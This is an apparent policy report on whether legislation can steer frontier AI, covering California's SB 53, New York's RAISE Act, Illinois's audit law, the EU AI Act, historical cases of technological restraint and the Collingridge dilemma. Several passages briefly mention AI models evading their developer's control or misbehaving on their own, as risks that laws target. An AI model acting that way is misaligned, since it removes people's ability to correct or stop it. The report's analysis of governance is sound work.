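# Steering advanced AI through legislation, and keeping it steered over time

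## What it means to steer AI by law

AI legislation is the body of statutes and regulations governing how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent, and much of it deals with fairly narrow matters such as faked images or hiring software. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for legislators, reports that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. A much smaller group of laws covers frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and legislators wrote these laws with larger harms in mind. The findings that open California's frontier law mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

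People disagree about whether laws can keep powerful AI directed toward broadly beneficial ends, and for how long. Some want binding law now, some think existing law and a resilient society are enough, and some think only an international halt would work. These positions are hard to judge without a definition of success, because a legislature can pass a law that every company complies with and AI can still develop exactly as it would have without it.

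### Direction, pace and uses

A law can steer AI by influencing which capabilities and safeguards developers build. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and to describe the safeguards they apply in response.

A law can also affect the pace of AI development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 US Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the federal government block models it judged unsafe, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Blocking a release slows development. Existing state laws do not limit how fast a company may train its next model.

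Finally, a law can restrict certain uses of a technology without restricting the technology itself. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A model that can recognize emotions in faces may still be sold for other purposes, but employers may not use it on their staff.

These overlap in practice. A compulsory test before release is meant to improve safeguards, but it also delays release by weeks. A ban on some use shrinks the market for the capability behind it, so fewer companies build that capability. Distinguishing them is still useful because evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, the workplace ban could succeed completely without affecting frontier training.

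### Three tests

In this report, steering means changing what is built or how it is used, in an intended direction, compared with what would have happened without the law. The three tests of steering are whether the law made a difference, whether that difference was in the intended direction, and whether it lasted.

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let Y₁(t) be the outcome at time t with the law in place, and Y₀(t) the outcome at the same time without it. The law's effect is

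E(t) = Y₁(t) − Y₀(t).

A law steers if its effect, E(t), has the sign its makers wanted for as long as the problem lasts. Once the law is in force, nobody can observe Y₀, the outcome without it. Researchers can only guess at Y₀, using evidence from companies the law does not cover, from other countries, or from the trend before the law passed.

Two invented laws show how the tests work. The first is set in a country with ten frontier developers, nine of which already publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company assesses and limits severe risks. Parliament passes a Posting Act requiring all ten to publish one, and within a year all ten have. A minister could boast of full compliance, but the Act produced only one additional framework, because the other nine developers were already publishing theirs.

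But the law's effect is measured against what would have happened without it by the same date, and that can change over time. Suppose that in the third year a price war would have led four of the nine companies to withdraw their frameworks, but the Act stops them. There are now ten frameworks instead of the five there would have been without the law, so its effect has grown from one framework to five, although no company has changed its conduct. A law that only codifies what firms already do can therefore steer later on, by preventing a retreat. It may not steer toward safety, though, because a company can keep its framework on its website while weakening the contents.

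California's SB 53 partly resembles the Posting Act. The statute's findings, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but add that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI and finds a similar pattern among American state bills, where the ambitious ones failed and the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 does go further than the Posting Act in penalizing a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so on paper the law lets it weaken its commitments as long as it does so publicly.

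Now suppose the same country passes a Testing Act instead. It bars developers from releasing a model until an outside laboratory has tried and failed to get usable help from it in making a pathogen. Developers release ten models a year. The Act reduces the number that give such help from four to one, a difference of three models in the intended direction.

The Testing Act could also go wrong in other ways. Developers might train their models on questions like the laboratory's, so that a model passes but still helps a more patient questioner. The law would then have changed how companies train without serving its purpose. The Act's effect might also fade. By the fifth year, the laboratory's questions could be stale, and four in ten models reaching the market could be dangerous again. Or a cheap safeguard that every company wanted anyway could have become available, so that only one model in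 ten would be dangerous with or without the Act. E is zero in both cases of fading, but a legislator ought to repair the Act if the questions are stale and consider repealing it if the safeguard has made it unnecessary.

The three tests don't measure whether a law is good. A statute that turned AI toward mass surveillance, as legislators intended, and kept it there for decades would pass all three. A law can also steer AI in a desirable direction but have drawbacks that outweigh the benefits.

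### The legal instruments

Legislators have a fairly small set of tools, most of them older than AI:

- A prohibition forbids a practice outright, as the EU does with nine uses of AI listed in European Commission's *AI Act*, eight of them since February 2025 and the ninth, covering "nudification" apps, from December 2026.
- A duty to disclose makes a company tell the public or an agency something it knows, such as its risk assessments or a serious incident.
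- Testing and licensing rules require a pass or a permit before a company may train, release or sell a model.
- Liability makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it afterwards.
- Public spending pays for things the market undersupplies; SB 53 provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the state finds the money.
- An export control restricts which foreigners may obtain a technology, as when a US directive of June 2026 blocked non-citizens' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

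Curl and Rozenshtein sort such tools by when they take effect. Licensing and testing before release try to prevent harm, incident reporting responds to it, and liability does some of each, because the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful in advance. Prevention makes most sense where a harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for any remedy. But it requires legislators to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, they can easily forbid too much. Waiting lets them learn from what actually goes wrong, but people are harmed in the meantime. Curl and Rozenshtein expect a workable regime to need both prevention and response. That seems right, though the worst harms on California's list may be too destructive for legislators to learn much from them afterwards.

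### Where law can take hold

To build a frontier model, a developer buys or rents specialised chips in large data centres. It gathers text and other data, then runs a long computation, called training, that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). More training then shapes how the model behaves. Staff test the model and may use it inside the company. Eventually the developer sells access over the internet or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Other firms build products on the model for the public to use.

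Law can act on anyone involved in making, distributing or using AI. Curl and Rozenshtein count seven kinds of actor: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, the firms that deploy applications, the platforms that support them, and end users. Export controls apply to chips, and the EU's requirement that model providers have a copyright policy affects the data they use. In the US, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, and over half the states restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material, which affects the people who distribute it. Rules that apply earlier in the supply chain are less targeted. A restriction on chips affects both medical research and weapons design, whereas a rule for hiring software affects only hiring.

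The state laws on frontier AI focus on developers because there are few of them and each makes its own decisions about training and safeguards. Legislators identify these developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and impose duties above a set compute threshold. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on operators of computing clusters and on auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown requirement.

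When a duty applies matters as much as which company it applies to. If a law applies only when a model is released, a developer can use its most capable model internally for as long as it likes without taking on any duty under that law. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

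### From foresight to conduct

Turning a worry about AI into a change in what a company does takes six steps: foresight, a statute, detailed rules, detection, sanctions and changed conduct. Each step can fail, and SB 53 illustrates where these failures can occur.

Foresight comes first because legislators can only write rules for harms they can describe. California's legislators acknowledged the limits of their foresight in their findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous later and require another law.

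The idea then has to become law. The legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A bill can also lose provisions before it passes. According to CSIS, a duty to retain an outside evaluator was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but was not in the final text.

Someone then has to turn the law's general words into detailed rules. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk precisely. It covers the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law is much less precise about how to look for that risk, and leaves the thresholds and methods to each developer's own framework. Similarly, the EU's AI Act states duties broadly,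 and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail.

California relies heavily on information from the companies to detect problems. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger or a violation. Illinois will add an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result.

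Only the attorney general can sue for a sanction, and may choose not to. Even after a suit, the company may pay the fine and carry on as before, or change little besides its paperwork. In either case, the law has done little to change the company's conduct.

If each of the six links held independently with a probability of 90%, the whole chain would hold about 53% of the time. At 80%, the figure drops to about 26%. The links are certainly not independent. A legislature that sees a problem clearly will probably write better rules about it, and many companies comply as soon as a law passes, long before anyone inspects them. Even so, strengthening one link has limited value when another is weak. Raising fines tenfold, for example, does nothing about violations that no one detects.

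### The main laws in December 2026

CSIS finds that nearly all the rules it compared impose the same four duties: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks, and reduce them. The laws differ more in scope. The EU covers more models and also counts violations of fundamental rights and damage to infrastructure as serious incidents, although it has postponed other parts of the AI Act. New York made its law more like California's before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois instead strengthened oversight, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

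The United States has no federal counterpart to these statutes; the June 2026 federal arrangement for testing models before release is voluntary. China's rules have a different emphasis. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's heavier enforcement there to requirements to label AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors.

*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine in the EU is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

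| Law | Main duties | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers: technical documentation and a copyright policy. Most capable models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
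| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework and transparency reports as in California; incident reports within 72 hours; registration with a new state office | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
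| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and an annual independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| China, rules on generative AI and labelling | Labels on AI-generated content; duties for providers of public services; sector rules | Generative AI measures from 15 August 2023; labelling from 1 September 2025 | No single figure; depends on the cybersecurity, data or other statute a provider breaks |

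## Whether the direction of a technology can be chosen

Some people doubt that any law could pass those three tests for long, because they doubt that anyone chooses where a technology goes. They argue that a useful technology gives power to whoever adopts it, and that rivals who abstain lose money, influence or territory to those who adopt. On this view, competition eventually fixes the direction, and a law that pushes the other way will either fail or weaken the country that obeys it. Historians use the term "technological determinism", usually critically, for the belief that technology follows its own path and pulls society along. If that belief is true of AI, laws like SB 53 will eventually have no effect, however well legislators draft them.

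### Competition as a selection process

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, makes a version of this argument that doesn't require technology to have a will of its own. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe agreed that a new technology only opens a door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new tool at first, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others either copy that group or gradually lose resources to it. Open fighting is rare because governments and companies imagine how a contest would go and adjust beforehand.

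Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms, but the policy lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon, and after 15 years of upheaval Japan had a government determined to modernize. Japan could keep to its choice only as long as stronger countries left it alone, and they did so for much of that time because it was an island.

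Japan's reprieve still lasted two hundred years. Dafoe argues about where competition eventually leads, without specifying how long it takes, and a legislature that held off a dangerous capability for even twenty years would have achieved a great deal. AI developers probably can't expect a reprieve like Japan's, since they watch one another closely and their products aren't separated by geography.

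The pressure from competition also varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tracked how twenty major technologies, such as railways and telephones, spread through nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. Countries adopted them faster when power was less concentrated among states, which supports the first two steps of the argument. But Milner and Solstad also stress that established industries and governments routinely obstruct new technology, and they cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how technologies spread. If domestic politics matters that much, competition alone doesn't determine the outcome. This is limited comfort, because those who obstructed new technology were mostly protecting their own trades. The study also measures how quickly countries adopted inventions, and offers little evidence about which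 ones people chose to make.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, applies the selection argument to AI, arguing that economic and military rivalry might override any attempt to slow development, especially without effective global oversight. Dafoe is a co-author, so the report is not independent support for the argument. But the report also describes governance as a possible means of steering AI, and argues that a large accident or a credible near miss could make further scaling politically or commercially impossible even if it remained technically feasible.

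### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power, used the term "technological momentum" for the way technologies become harder to steer as they grow. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, rejected determinism and treated technologies as systems that include companies, managers and laws as well as machines. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a commentary on his 1983 history of power networks, describes their development as a product of social pressures as well as technical possibilities. On this view, people can shape a young technology, but changing it becomes expensive as the system acquires factories, trained staff, investors and customers who depend on it.

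One of Hughes's examples shows how the parts of a system come to depend on each other. When shipbuilders switched to iron hulls and electric motors, the new magnetic fields disturbed the compass. Longer-range guns made the resulting errors worse. Inventors funded by a naval arms race responded with the gyrocompass, which does not rely on magnetism. By then, undoing the first change would have meant dealing with several others.

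Momentum could make an early legal choice last for decades, even a bad one, but if competition decides the outcome, a choice that weakens a country will eventually be undone. Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate the effect of momentum. Electric cars and wind power may have arrived late mainly because they were worse or more expensive for a long time, and earlier investment might not have changed much. Momentum also needn't last forever. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend Hughes's account to mature systems, which people may reorganize, fight over or abandon.

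Momentum still gives legislators a reason to act early, although early on they know least about a technology's effects. This is the Collingridge dilemma.

### Five technologies

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and useful in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in it over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010. Production has almost ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

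The second step of the determinist argument failed here because the treaty changed the consequences of staying out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries that stayed out would lose markets. From 1990, a fund also helped poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. Good substitutes for many uses were not yet on sale when governments signed, but chemical companies developed them faster once they knew there would be a market.

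After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning of people. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, although researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. Restraint on editing human embryos has been less complete. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025, so the restraint may not last.

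China punished He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, though no treaty required it to. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers human genetic modification a notable example of countries independently holding back from something that would make them more competitive. It probably would make them more competitive over generations, but a government deciding this year would see almost no advantage, because edited children take twenty years to grow up.

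**Civil nuclear power.** Nuclear plants supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and now supply about 9%. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, while France gets around two thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants. Two neighbours with similar technology, in the same economic union, therefore made opposite choices. It is harder to say how far safety fears caused the wider decline, because American utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, as costs rose and demand grew more slowly than they had forecast. Successful restraint can also do harm, since many of the plants that utilities built instead of nuclear ones burned coal.

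The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after a campaign about cost, noise and damage to the atmosphere. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, but only 14 aircraft entered airline service. The Soviet rival carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing did very well selling slower aircraft, although the determinist argument implies that abstaining should have hurt America. Concorde burned so much fuel that it might have failed even without the American ban, so the law's effect is uncertain. President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban in June 2025.

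The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union joined, then expanded a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

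This is the best of the five cases for the determinists, because the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and cheated on a large scale. Even so, the second step of the determinists' argument does not quite hold. President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive programme in 1969, and the United States lost nothing decisive as a result. The Soviet weapons added little to what the country's nuclear weapons already provided. The secret programme could still have killed millions of people, so the treaty failed seriously whether or not the balance of power shifted.

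### What made restraint possible

A simple inequality helps to organize these cases. A government or company that cares only about its own interests will abstain from a technology when

h + p·s > g.

Here g is what it would gain by adopting the technology instead of the best alternative, h is the harm it expects to suffer itself, s is the penalty others would impose, and p is the probability that they find out. A good substitute lowers g. Visible harm raises h, or at least makes people believe the harm is real, and easy verification raises p.

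Having few producers helps because the inequality has to hold for each of them. If each producer independently has a 95% chance of abstaining, the chance that they all abstain is about 86% with three producers, 60% with ten, and 8% with fifty.

| Technology | Substitute | Visible harm | Few producers | Easy to verify | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Within a few years | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Near-total phase-out |
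| Human cloning and gene editing | For most families | Partly | No | Partly | Rare breaches |
| Civil nuclear power | Coal, gas, later renewables | Yes, after accidents | Yes | Yes | Differs by country |
| Supersonic airliners | Ordinary jets | Yes, noise | Yes | Yes | Small fleet, retired in 2003 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No | Treaty secretly breached |
| Frontier AI | Weak | Partly | Yes, for now | Partly | Undecided |

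These scores are rough judgements, and five cases can't establish which of the four factors matters most. But the Soviet programme suggests that having few producers and an available substitute is not enough if nobody can check compliance. Compliance was easier to check for CFCs. In 2018, scientists monitoring the air noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

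Frontier AI scores worst on substitutes. An older or narrower model can do many jobs, but a company or army that wants the most capable system has no harmless equivalent to buy. So g is large, and it probably grows as models improve.

AI's harms are only partly visible. People can see fraud, faked images and lost jobs, but the catastrophes that frontier AI laws mention have not happened, and a developer may reasonably doubt that its own next model will cause one. CFC makers also doubted the science, but the ozone hole gave governments a measurable warning while there was still time to act. An AI disaster might come with no comparable warning.

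Few companies develop frontier models, because training one takes enormous numbers of scarce chips. AI scores best on this factor, but the score will worsen for any fixed level of capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together, these trends divide the cost of training a model of a given capability by about 4.5 each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $540,000 to match in five years. The trends may well slow, but a ban that only a few companies need to obey now could later require thousands to comply.

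Compliance with limits on AI can be partly verified. Large data centres are hard to hide and chips can be counted, but it is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are computing. Anyone with a finished model can also copy it like any other file.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Five examples chosen for their fame may be misleading, and two researchers have looked more widely. Grace lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), geoengineering and much medical research. The entries are Grace's own guesses, mostly a line each. According to one entry, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban lasted and made a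 difference, but it is a poor argument for caution.

Grace also points out that people neglect useful inventions that nobody is trying to stop. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939. Grace believes the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), published in Verfassungsblog by Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and governance, collects historical cases of technologies that were delayed or abandoned. Some delays had nothing to do with caution, such as the five thousand years that weavers worked before someone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Other cases involved deliberate choices, such as the American, British and Soviet decisions to abandon radiological "death dust" weapons, or the treaties that ended Vietnam-era weather control. In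 England, investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, which suggests that investors' uncertainty about the law can hold back a technology even when no ban exists. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis.

A list of successful restraint leaves out the attempts that failed, so it can't show how often restraint works. Someone looking for restraint may also see it where there was none. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to cultural preference, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. But batteries in 1910 stored little energy, and buyers may simply have wanted to drive further. Counting a case as restraint requires knowing that people would otherwise have built the technology, just as measuring a law's effect requires knowing what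 would have happened without it.

Maas replies that the bias also runs the other way. Weapons that governments built are famous, while proposals they rejected get little mention or leave no public record. People looking back also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Both points are plausible, but nobody knows how many successes or failures are missing from the list, so the biases may not cancel out. The list refutes the claim that competition always wins, but it can't be used to estimate a probability for AI.

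A better test would start with every project of one kind and follow each one forward. The record on nuclear weapons comes close to this. Maas reports that governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 national programmes, and that most ended without a bomb. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, including all the great powers. If AI followed a similar pattern, many countries would hold back while the leaders carried on, which would do little about the most capable systems.

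Maas does not think the historical record makes restraint on AI likely. Governments found it easier to abandon projects that had distant and uncertain benefits, were run by a single institution or faced public hostility. These features are weaker or missing in AI, where companies can sell each intermediate model while they work on the next, and many organisations are developing the technology. Maas considers restraint a backup strategy worth studying.

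### Slowing some work and speeding up other work

Most of these cases involve stopping something. A law can also change which of two technologies advances faster, and the quantitative evidence for this is better. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues studied car industry patents across 80 countries over several decades. They sorted the patents into "dirty" ones for internal combustion engines and "clean" ones for electric, hybrid or hydrogen vehicles, then compared each firm's inventions with the fuel prices it faced, including tax. Because taxes differ between countries and firms sell in different places, some firms faced much higher prices than others in the same year.

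Firms facing higher fuel prices shifted toward clean inventions. A fuel price 10% higher went with roughly 10% more clean patents and with fewer dirty ones. Since taxes affect the fuel price, this is fairly direct evidence that governments can change what companies invent without forbidding anything. Some of the extra patents may not have been useful, because a company can patent an idea that is never used in a car.

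Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence. Firms that had mostly made dirty inventions tended to make more of them, and they drew on the work of others around them. Aghion and colleagues simulated how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology. Path dependence makes such a policy expensive in its early years but helps it later, once firms have experience with clean technology.

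In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general strategy called differential technological development, which is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection is ready in time. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in year 4 and a defence against it in year 7, leaving people exposed for three years. Delaying the danger by one year and advancing the defence by two closes the gap. A law that delays both by one year still leaves people exposed for three years. Proposals to slow all AI research equally have the same problem, unless people use the extra time for something that would otherwise have fallen behind.

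In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe gave the example of the seat belt, which someone could in principle have invented before the car. A vaccine developed before an outbreak is a similar defence, and cheap solar power is a substitute for something harmful. Dafoe considers the idea important and regards AI safety research as an instance of it, because it means putting more effort into safety than the market would.

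But Dafoe also gives reasons to doubt that people can reliably choose a technology's direction. They have to find two feasible technical paths, and investors are already searching hard for the next workable step. The choice must also be one that nobody else would make anyway. Then they have to predict which path is safer, taking into account the later inventions each will lead to. Policymakers who wanted cleaner cars had a much easier job, because they knew which fuel did the damage and could tax it by the litre. No input to AI is so clearly tied to harm, so a tax on training compute would raise the cost of a model that finds software flaws for criminals, but also of one that finds the same flaws so that engineers can fix them. Legislators can more easily pay for clearly protective work, such as vaccine research or better security for hospitals and power grids, because they don't have to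 predict which AI model will be dangerous.

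## Legislating before the effects are known

David Collingridge, who worked in the technology policy unit at the University of Aston in Britain, described the dilemma that now carries his name in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them and have to be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that they rarely have both at once:

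- **Early ignorance.** While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so.
- **Late entrenchment.** By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.
- **Conclusion.** Attempts to control a technology therefore tend to come too soon to be well aimed or too late to be affordable.

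In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. Today the problems are obvious, but the design is hard to change.

The conclusion follows only if there is no useful period in between. Let K be the year in which legislators know enough to write a sensible rule, D the number of years they need to pass it and bring it into force, and R the year after which change costs more than people will pay. Control is possible when

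K + D < R.

If K is 2028, D is two years and R is 2029, the law arrives a year late. Croy thinks many technologies spend years in a middle state where people can predict some of the effects. Parson (2016) adds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial democracies have managed many environmental and safety risks well since the 1970s, so the dilemma can't always prevent effective control. For AI, K and R vary widely from one harm to another.

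### Which harms people foresaw

By the end of 2023, governments had foreseen the main catastrophic risks in outline. In the Bletchley Declaration that November, 28 countries and the EU expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They could foresee these risks partly because, as Parson points out, a new technology often does its damage by a familiar route. For example, a pathogen spreads the same way whether its maker learned from a textbook or a chatbot.

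In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, recalled that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected future models to help with biological weapons or to misbehave on their own. It was less clear what form these dangers would take, or how to test for them or reduce them. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly had trouble with fixed lists in its own voluntary safety rules. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% looks like an illustration rather than a measurement, but it comes from a company that had to work with such a list.

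Harms that depend on how people use AI were the hardest to foresee. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention emotional dependence on chatbots, yet since 2024 several American families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites legal scholar Florence G'sell's view that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. Legislators can also miss a whole kind of product. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models. EU lawmakers wrote the current ones after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

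So K came early for the broad categories of catastrophe and later for workable tests. For dependence on chatbots, it came only after millions of people were using them.

### How quickly AI becomes entrenched

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But having many users doesn't in itself make a product hard to change. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Data centres have all of these, but the models that run in them are easier to change. A developer that sells access over the internet can alter its model for every customer at once, and usually replaces it before long.

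Published weights are different because nobody can recall the copies. For a model that anyone can download, R is the day of release.

Companies and public services are also coming to depend on AI. Amodei says that models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies by mid-2026, although four years earlier they had struggled to write one sensible line. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) warns that organisations keep deploying AI in critical infrastructure, where people may notice a problem only after it has done serious harm. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought competition made this kind of dependence worse, because rivals concentrate on improving one design and stop exploring alternatives.

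Even so, legislatures have sometimes acted quickly after a technology was already in use. California enacted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, about a year after the first widely reported lawsuit over a teenager's death. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators could comply by changing how their chatbots behave, without replacing anything expensive.

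### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. When such a decision is wrong, people find out quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and undoing it costs little. His advice favours low fixed costs, many small units over a few large ones, and keeping several options open.

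The same advice applies to laws. Suppose a legislature is choosing between two versions of a rule for AI companies. The first is a permanent statute that nobody monitors. If it is mistaken, it wastes $10 million a year for eight years before the legislature repeals it, and repeal costs another $20 million, for a total of $100 million. The second is a rule that an agency reviews every two years. Monitoring costs $5 million whether or not the rule is mistaken. A mistake wastes $10 million a year for two years and costs $3 million to fix, for a total of $23 million. If q is the probability that the rule is mistaken, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 100q for the permanent statute and 5 + 23q for the reviewed rule. The reviewed rule has the lower expected cost when q is above about 6.5%.

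Croy objects that nobody has these numbers early on, when the advice is supposed to help. A legislator in 1908 who couldn't foresee air pollution also couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring it. This is a good objection, but rough estimates may be enough. If monitoring cost four times as much in the example, the reviewed rule would still be cheaper whenever q was above 26%. Legislators regulating frontier AI should probably expect to be wrong more often than that.

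A more serious limitation is that some mistakes about AI can't be corrected. A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later if the delay proves unnecessary, but no later decision can undo the harm if published weights help someone make a pathogen. Collingridge's advice therefore favours delay in such cases, although delay also harms patients if the model would have helped doctors treat them sooner.

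### Relying on existing law

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", in which people may try out new technologies without prior approval while the government enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes a related case in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that the law already prohibits fraud committed with AI and lets people sue those who injure them, and that judges can apply these general rules to new cases as they arise, so nobody has to predict how the technology will develop.

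Dickinson also expects early statutes to do damage. Legislators can't gather all the scattered information that a detailed rule needs, and the largest companies are best placed to shape the rules and comply with them. Dickinson notes that the small platform Bluesky withdrew from Mississippi when the state required social media platforms to verify their users' ages.

*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, offers more evidence for this view, although they reject Thierer's conclusion. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and personal computers made most of the act obsolete almost at once. The government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better.

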